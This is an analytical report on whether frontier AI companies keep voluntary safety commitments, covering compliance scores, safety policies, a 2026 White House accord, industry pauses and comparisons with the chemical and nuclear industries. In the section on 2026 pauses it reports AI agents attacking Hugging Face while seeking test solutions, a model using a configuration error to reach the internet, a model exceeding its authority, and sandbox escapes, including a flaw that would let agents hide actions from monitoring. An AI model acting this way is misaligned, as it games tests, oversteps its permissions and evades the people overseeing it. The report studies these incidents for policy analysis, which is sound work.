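| Report unsuitable uses of their models | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information about risks through a forum | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower teams responsible for trust and safety | 2 |
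| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which does not fit its scores for individual companies.) Customers have little reason to pay for a programme to detect theft by a developer's staff, although a stolen model could do great harm to outsiders.

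A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some promises made little sense for firms that mostly don't build models. Other scores may be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, often because the commitments were vague.

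It is also hard to tell whether the promises changed anything. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The Forum's members may have taken their promises more seriously, but they also had larger budgets and may already have been doing much of what they promised. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed.

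### The Seoul commitments and the missing reports

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that could cost them much more. Each agreed to publish a policy defining the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The policies were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Four more companies signed later. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 had published a policy, according to a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not. xAI had published only a draft. It said it would finish the policy within three months but took about six.

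Anyone could check whether a company had published a policy, but it was much harder to check whether the company had kept its promise to hold back a dangerous model, because each company set its own thresholds and ran most of the tests itself. The eight companies that missed the deadline got some bad publicity but could keep selling their models.

Companies have also released models without first publishing the safety reports that outsiders expected. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later, saying that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report about six weeks later.

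Whether the companies broke their promises depends on what words such as "significant" and "frontier" mean, and each company decided for itself whether its model qualified. A report published three weeks after a model's release may be just as thorough, but customers and outside researchers can't use it to object beforehand.

Independent scorecards measure how well companies prepare for danger, as well as whether they publish policies. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), reproduces grades from the summer 2025 index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. For planning against existential risks, Anthropic got a D, Google DeepMind got a D−, and OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Zhipu and DeepSeek all got an F. No company scored above a D in this category in the December 2025 index either.

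These grades measure something different from Wang and colleagues' scores. OpenAI could rank first for keeping the 2023 promises and still get an F for existential safety, because the promises required so little in that area. A company that keeps all its promises may therefore still release unsafe systems.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a condition to its safety policy. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

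The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when criminals can use an equally capable model that lacks them. But the last condition could permit a large reduction. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a careless rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk would be a stronger limit, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met that condition.

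Anthropic made a broader change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The first version, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the central pledge as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

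Anthropic had defined the first levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, so the pledge became vaguer as the danger increased. It also proved hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these tests were not enough to show the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

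Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally", and promises to follow them only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is largest for the most capable systems, such as an AI that could make two years of AI progress in one. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that the system won't cause a catastrophe on its own and that no user or employee could use it to cause one. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests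 of its models' behaviour, and published reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. A company could keep all of these promises and still be unable to make that argument.

Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it believes its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. That test is close to this report's standard for unsafe deployment, because it counts harm to everyone. But Anthropic makes the judgement itself, and version 3.0 requires outside review only in certain circumstances. When Anthropic published that version, it said none of its models at the time required such a review.

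### Retreat under pressure, or good sense?

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: ambiguous tests had weakened the public case that its models were dangerous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could easily meet the highest safety requirements alone. As an example of the third, it cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that meeting the strictest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

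Other statements emphasized competition more. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The news site Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to *Business Insider*.

Critics can therefore read the change as a retreat under competitive pressure. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would not lower the total risk and might raise it. It says that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

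A careful developer that pauses can increase the risk of a catastrophe if its absence makes rivals more dangerous. Suppose the developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk and three rivals add 2 points each, for a total of about 7%. If the developer pauses and its rivals don't change, the total falls to about 6%. But the rivals might become more dangerous if they lost access to its safety research or hired its engineers. If each rival then added more than an extra third of a point, the total risk would be higher than before the pause.

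But the old pledge applied only when Anthropic could not make its own model safe enough. Anthropic might then add 4 percentage points of risk instead of 1, for a total of 10%. A pause would increase total risk only if each rival added over 1.33 points more than before. The defence is therefore weakest in the situation the pledge covered.

In Gan's model, a single firm that slowed down sharply reduced total risk. But that firm could keep up its safety research while slowing down, whereas Anthropic expects a developer that falls behind to lose influence and the ability to do useful research. The defence depends on that expectation, which nobody has tested.

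The timing makes the change look more like a retreat. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Since October 2024, its policy had also already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without safeguards.

The revision changed what Anthropic must do when it is unsure whether rivals will match its safeguards. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that they will. Under the old policy it would still have had to pause, because no rival had clearly gone ahead without such safeguards. The new policy requires a pause only if Anthropic is confident that rivals will match it, and 70% falls short of that. In the assurance game described at the start, a two-thirds chance that the other company would hold back was enough to make holding back the better choice, so a company that waits for near-certainty may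 race when it would be better off holding back.

The safeguards Anthropic kept are better evidence of good faith. It had promised stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that might help people who have basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It activated them in May 2025, even though it wasn't sure its models had reached the threshold. Its new policy keeps safeguards at least as strong, regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own, which suggests that one company's promise can influence others.

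However, Anthropic describes the cost of these safeguards as reasonable, and a company retreating under pressure would also keep its easy promises and drop the hard ones. The strongest evidence would be a demanding measure that lowers the total risk whatever rivals do, such as preventing a company's own staff from misusing a powerful model. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt controls that bind everyone, including the chief executive. Its own plan addresses this danger mainly by recording and analysing what people and AI systems do inside the company, which is a serious measure but easier to carry out than the recommended controls.

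Both readings probably contain some truth, since a company that paused alone would lose ground to competitors and might achieve nothing. Either way, the revision is evidence against the strong version of the claim, because Anthropic was the company most closely identified with a promise to pause and it concluded that it could not keep that promise alone. It now thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers.

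Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so it could drop its pledge without breaking it. The changelog of a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July 2026, for a total of nine versions in under three years. The company's revenue kept growing rapidly after the change in February, so any commercial penalty was too small to stand out.

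### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on AI in which each company agrees to four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text in detail.

The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator each check that the controls work, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems.

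An outside auditor could provide the checks that the 2023 commitments lacked, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards or testing methods. The company can choose and pay its own auditor and does not have to publish the results. No federal agency supervises compliance, and no rule specifies what the board must do if the auditor finds a serious problem. A company could therefore keep every layer in place, receive an alarming audit, and release the model while still working on a solution.

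The government has added some pressure since then. On 4 October, Trump announced a group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The force soon told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

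On 3 December the task force met with the companies and set the first deadlines. SpaceX attended in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the dates the White House announced.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
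| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the deadlines do not change that, but they make some failures easier to see. If a company has not hired an auditor by the end of December, journalists and officials can ask why. However, a company can meet that deadline by hiring a lenient auditor, just as a Seoul signatory could meet its deadline by publishing a weak policy.

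The six companies also have reasons outside the accord to cooperate. Its text raises the possibility of turning the four layers into law, and the FTC is already investigating several leading AI companies. If the six meet the deadlines, it will be hard to tell whether they were keeping their word or trying to avoid stricter rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) calls voluntary commitments the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems, but also the weakest design of the six arrangements it compares.

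Most of the deadlines are for setting up the audit system. The White House has set no date by which an auditor must finish examining a model, and the public may never learn what the auditors find.

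## Why did AI companies hold back models in 2026?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back a model or stopped some of their training in the second half of 2026. They presented these pauses as their own decisions, and none cited an order from a regulator or a court. Stopping work costs a company more than publishing a policy does, so the pauses are better evidence of how far a company will restrain itself than promises are.

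### The incidents and the pauses

In July, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that OpenAI concluded they had been looking for the test's solutions. Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could have done catastrophic damage. He acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at other companies, including his own.

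In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026), says the pause lasted two weeks, though the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Less than a week after that date, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after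 internal safety tests* (2026).

Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September safety and security concerns had delayed one of the company's Muse models. The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November affects pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model.

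| What the company held back | How long | What came before | Rivals' releases around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training, August | Two weeks, or longer for the largest run | Attack on Hugging Face | DeepSeek's experimental V4 Flash |
| Anthropic: external cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training, August | Several weeks | Less severe incidents of its own | GPT-6 Astra |
| Meta: a Muse model, by September | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | GPT-6 Astra |
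| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | A research model reached the internet | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Shelved | Poor results in internal tests | Four Gemini 4 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Gemini 4 Neon |

Rivals kept releasing models throughout. DeepSeek released a test model in August, as reported in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to Amodei's plans, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Another critical piece, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, gives the dates of Anthropic's releases and points out that the company kept releasing products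 while it delayed training. Anthropic has also held back some newer models from general release until it can detect misuse better.

### What has happened since October?

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some found ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed those weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that evaluates AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several more, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

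In December OpenAI agreed to give more developers and businesses access to its Astra models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January, or later if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

These pauses are short compared with the speed of development. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make 92 weeks' worth of progress at the previous year's pace in one year, instead of 104. Anthropic's pause is only partial, because smaller-scale research continues, according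 to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

But a six-week delay is a significant sacrifice when rivals are close behind. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Why might a company have stopped?

After an escape, fear for its own business would be reason enough for a company to act. A company can learn from an incident like the one in July that it has underestimated its own risk. It may then find that a safety measure it had declined to buy is worth the money, even if its values have not changed.

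Some of the caution in 2026 also protected the companies' own property. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to make its model weights more secure and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Stolen weights could endanger the public, but the weights are also among the company's most valuable assets. Customers also have little use for a model that exceeds its authority, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra even if it ignored everyone else's safety.

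The companies also had legal reasons to hold back. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered losses might sue. Under a negligence rule, a company that kept training after an escape would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care. The FTC was also investigating several leading AI companies. If the companies paused mainly because they feared courts and regulators, the pauses support the strong version of the claim but not the unaided version.

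Employees may also have pushed companies to hold back models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, warned in September that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, echoed him. A company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers can't easily ignore them. But these warnings came after the August pauses, so they can explain only the later ones.

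OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning share offerings. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it worked on safety, but Anthropic went ahead and raised $81 billion in November. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had listed a delay of more than a month in pretraining among the risks to investors. After the listing, Amodei presented the delay as a sign of care. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay pretraining, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone will decide when the delay ends.

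Share prices don't show clearly whether investors reward such delays. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's November essay, but MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. In September, AI shares fell after several chief executives called for an industry-wide slowdown. Investors might welcome one company's delay and dislike a general slowdown, but two price movements are too little evidence to establish that.

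Moral concern is the hardest motive to test because a company can claim it without giving anything up. Altman wrote in November that he loves technological acceleration but loves people more, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A long delay that hurts the company's competitive position would be more persuasive. Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. The delay began five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have caused it. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. But a company that markets itself as the careful one may expect to benefit from these sacrifices later.

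The table lists evidence that could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | Internal estimates of what an accident would cost the company | General warnings to investors |
| Fear of regulators or lawsuits | Legal advice or official warnings just before a pause | The FTC's investigation |
| Employee pressure | Threats to resign, or refusals to work on a model | A joint statement and a prominent warning |
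| Share offerings | Advice from bankers about when to pause or announce a pause | Dates of filings, listings and announcements |
| Moral concern | A costly pause that mainly protects outsiders | The companies' own accounts of their costs |

Most of the decisive evidence is private. Judging by the dates alone, OpenAI seems to have paused training twice in response to newly discovered danger, either to other people or to its own finances and legal position. That explanation fits Anthropic's November delay less well if, as Amodei says, no incident prompted it. But by then he had urged every frontier company to act as if it had suffered the Hugging Face attack itself.

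### The calls to slow down together

While some companies paused alone, many of their leaders and employees said this could not last. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later passed 1,200. They wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

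The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. They disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

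Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Taken literally, this was wrong, since OpenAI paused some training within weeks. But a company that stops for two weeks to repair its security is still competing. The July statement was about a slowdown long enough for safety research and government to catch up, which no company has attempted alone.

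In his September essay, Amodei explained why he had come to want such a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of work on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk of serious failure.

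He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law makes this difficult.
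- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other is complying.

The second step could include checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, so that a model that reached a certain capability level could not advance further until its developer produced evidence that it was safe. For the third step, Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to agree on. He expected testing before release to be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI to be harder still.

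Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He also welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk posted "Dario is right", as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations counts Google's leaders among those who agreed within a day. In July, Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, had already named Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, among the prominent supporters of having the ability to slow down.

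Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own delay. He was in effect defending the strong version of the claim that self-interest is enough, since a company that delays a model until it has fixed the problems it notices does not need an agreement with its rivals.

The only step companies took at once was to give evaluators access, and this has proved harder than it sounded. thezvi reports that evaluators are not getting the full access an employee would have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

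### Do the leaders want safety or an advantage?

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks whether the proposed slowdown is a pause for safety or a strategic retreat, and argues that commercial rivals rarely hold back when large profits are at stake. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, repeats the charge of regulatory capture and adds that Amodei does not say how to constrain the regulators themselves.

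A joint slowdown could benefit the leading companies. Each would save money on training, and customers could not switch to a faster-moving developer. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company could therefore support a slowdown for profit alone. But a rule that benefits the leaders might still make everyone safer. If it covered only frontier models, it would not affect a small company like Argil unless Argil tried to build one.

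Companies that wanted only to protect their position would also have little reason to reveal how fast they are advancing. But in November, OpenAI decided to publish its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though it considers the figures commercially sensitive. Such figures shorten the monitoring lag if rivals can trust them. OpenAI also said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". These statements fit a firm in an assurance game, although a firm in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same thing to persuade its rivals to stop.

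### Stopping after the accident

The pauses confirm the weak version of the claim. Several companies gave up time in a close race, and OpenAI used its September pause to find and repair faults. It is harder to argue that the companies were careful enough. OpenAI's agents attacked another company before the August pause, and another of its models escaped 23 days after the company resumed its largest training run. The faults it found in late September suggest that its earlier training had been less secure than it believed. Keeping GPT-6.1 Astra from the public isn't enough, because using a system inside the company can also be an unsafe deployment.

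Stopping after a small accident prevents a catastrophe only if the small accident comes first. If each escape has a 5% chance of being a catastrophe instead of a warning, a company that waits for an escape before each round of repairs has about a 14% chance of a catastrophe within three escapes. Later warnings may also cost much more than the first. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

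Amodei's November proposals also give a rough idea of how much competition limits caution, even at the company most willing to slow down alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic has been willing to wait on its own. Anthropic calls its own rule an experiment and may extend it.

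## Have other dangerous industries restrained themselves?

Frontier AI companies have a track record of only a few years, but other dangerous industries have much longer ones. The table compares four cases by who would suffer from carelessness, whether others could observe it, who could punish it, and what role the state played.

| Case | Who bore the harm | Could others observe conduct? | Who could punish? | The state's part |
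|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical makers' Responsible Care programme, from 1989 | Workers and neighbours | Emissions yes, management barely | The trade association, by expelling members | Regulated pollution but didn't enforce the programme |
| US nuclear operators, after 1979 | Neighbours and all other operators | Yes, through regular inspections | Fellow chief executives, an insurer and a regulator | Could shut a plant |
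| Genetic engineers, 1974–75 | Laboratory staff first, then possibly anyone | Partly, through publications | Colleagues, journals and funders | Paid for much of the research |
| Boeing's 737 MAX, 2011–19 | Passengers and crews | Poorly | Regulators, courts and airlines | Had to certify the aircraft |

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

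The programme required companies to take certain steps but didn't specify the results they had to achieve. Each company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target and could comply by using less office paper. Companies also assessed their own progress. One board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, cut their toxic emissions faster than other firms. It used the emissions reports that US law requires from factories, for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility's emissions with the amount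 expected for its size and line of business.

The firms that joined the programme polluted more than similar firms, and they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after the programme began than before, while non-members began to improve faster.

It is less certain that the programme slowed its members' improvement. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the effect was no longer statistically significant, though this method can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement.

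Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants had roughly 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year than comparable plants outside the programme, although their toxic pollution was about 16% higher. Self-interest could explain the difference, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

Critics blamed the lack of outside checks, and the association added them. In 2002 its spokesman told The Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). From 2005, members had to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary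 self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

These results matter for the White House accord, which also relies on outside auditors. An auditor can confirm that a company has a safety system without finding out whether the system makes anyone safer. Andrew King later concluded in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

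King and Lenox suggest that an underlying reason for the programme's failure was that the companies had joined to protect their shared reputation. Unlike a fishing community, which has to leave fish in the sea to protect its catch, an industry can try to protect its reputation by changing what people think instead of how it behaves. AI companies could do the same, and outsiders would find it harder to detect, because no law gives researchers ten years of comparable data on how dangerous each company's models are. The accord has only six signatories, though, compared with about 160 for Responsible Care, so a company that fell behind would be easier to notice.

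### Nuclear power: hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American utilities that owned nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, telling his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant in the country.

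A utility in that position has a selfish reason to pay for safety at plants it doesn't own. Suppose an accident at any plant would cost each of 26 utilities $1 billion. If inspections halved a 1% yearly chance of an accident at one plant, they would save the other 25 utilities an average of $5 million each per year, or $125 million in total. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million.

Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the government's nuclear regulator, thinks the utilities acted because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, required all reactor owners to contribute to the damages after a large accident. But in 1979 each would have owed at most $5 million per reactor, so the fear of losing the whole business was probably the stronger reason.

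INPO's inspections were much more demanding than Responsible Care's self-assessments. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, part of the official report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes how they worked at the time. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. Some were permanent inspectors and the others were on loan from the industry, though not from the site's own utility. The team spent two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing its report. Between inspections, INPO now tracks data such as each plant's power history and number of incidents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

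Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade, a practice one chief executive called "management by embarrassment". An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown.

INPO kept the grades and reports from the public. When it used to circulate its reports throughout the industry, inspectors softened their criticism because chief executives worried about the risks of putting it in writing. Inspectors became franker once only the plant's owner received the report. Secrecy did less harm than it would have in the chemical industry, because the owners' insurer could see the grades and INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems.

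The insurer, a mutual owned by the utilities, charged less for plants with good grades. It also required any utility that left INPO to arrange equally thorough oversight, and none ever left. AI companies have no comparable insurer that could make inspections a condition of catastrophe cover.

Embarrassment did not always work. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO inspected again, wrote to the owner and met its executives, but the problems continued. Although INPO supplied much of the expertise and peer pressure, the plant kept operating until the NRC, the federal regulator, shut it in March 1987, more than two years after the first of these reports. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting the plant, an industry panel set up by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives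 lost their jobs.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a surprising success for self-regulation. The safety record supports this view. US nuclear plants have had no major accident since 1979, and Taylor and Wolak report that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell faster after Three Mile Island than before. However, nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because in the same years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its own oversight, a few experienced companies took over many of the plants, and owners gained stronger financial reasons to keep reactors running reliably.

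Regulators had also removed much of the temptation to take risks. They set the price of electricity to cover a utility's reasonable costs, so an owner gained little by running a reactor beyond safe limits. Taylor and Wolak warn that this protection is weaker where plants sell power on an open market. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that costs $15 per megawatt-hour to run might normally sell its power for $55, so staying open for one more hour would bring in $40,000 above its running costs. At the $3,000 price that Texas reached in the summer of 2011, the same hour would bring in almost $3 million. An AI company that expects to win a market by releasing first is more like an owner selling at the Texas price than a regulated utility.

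The threat of closure may also be weaker for AI. The nuclear industry's fear of being shut down was realistic because a country can get its electricity from other sources. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banks, which took excessive risks before the 2008 crisis and did not face a comparable threat afterwards because the economy depended on them. As more businesses depend on AI, its developers will increasingly be in a similar position to the banks. Anthropic's rapid growth in the quarter of the Hugging Face attack suggests that customers do not yet punish the whole industry for one company's failure.

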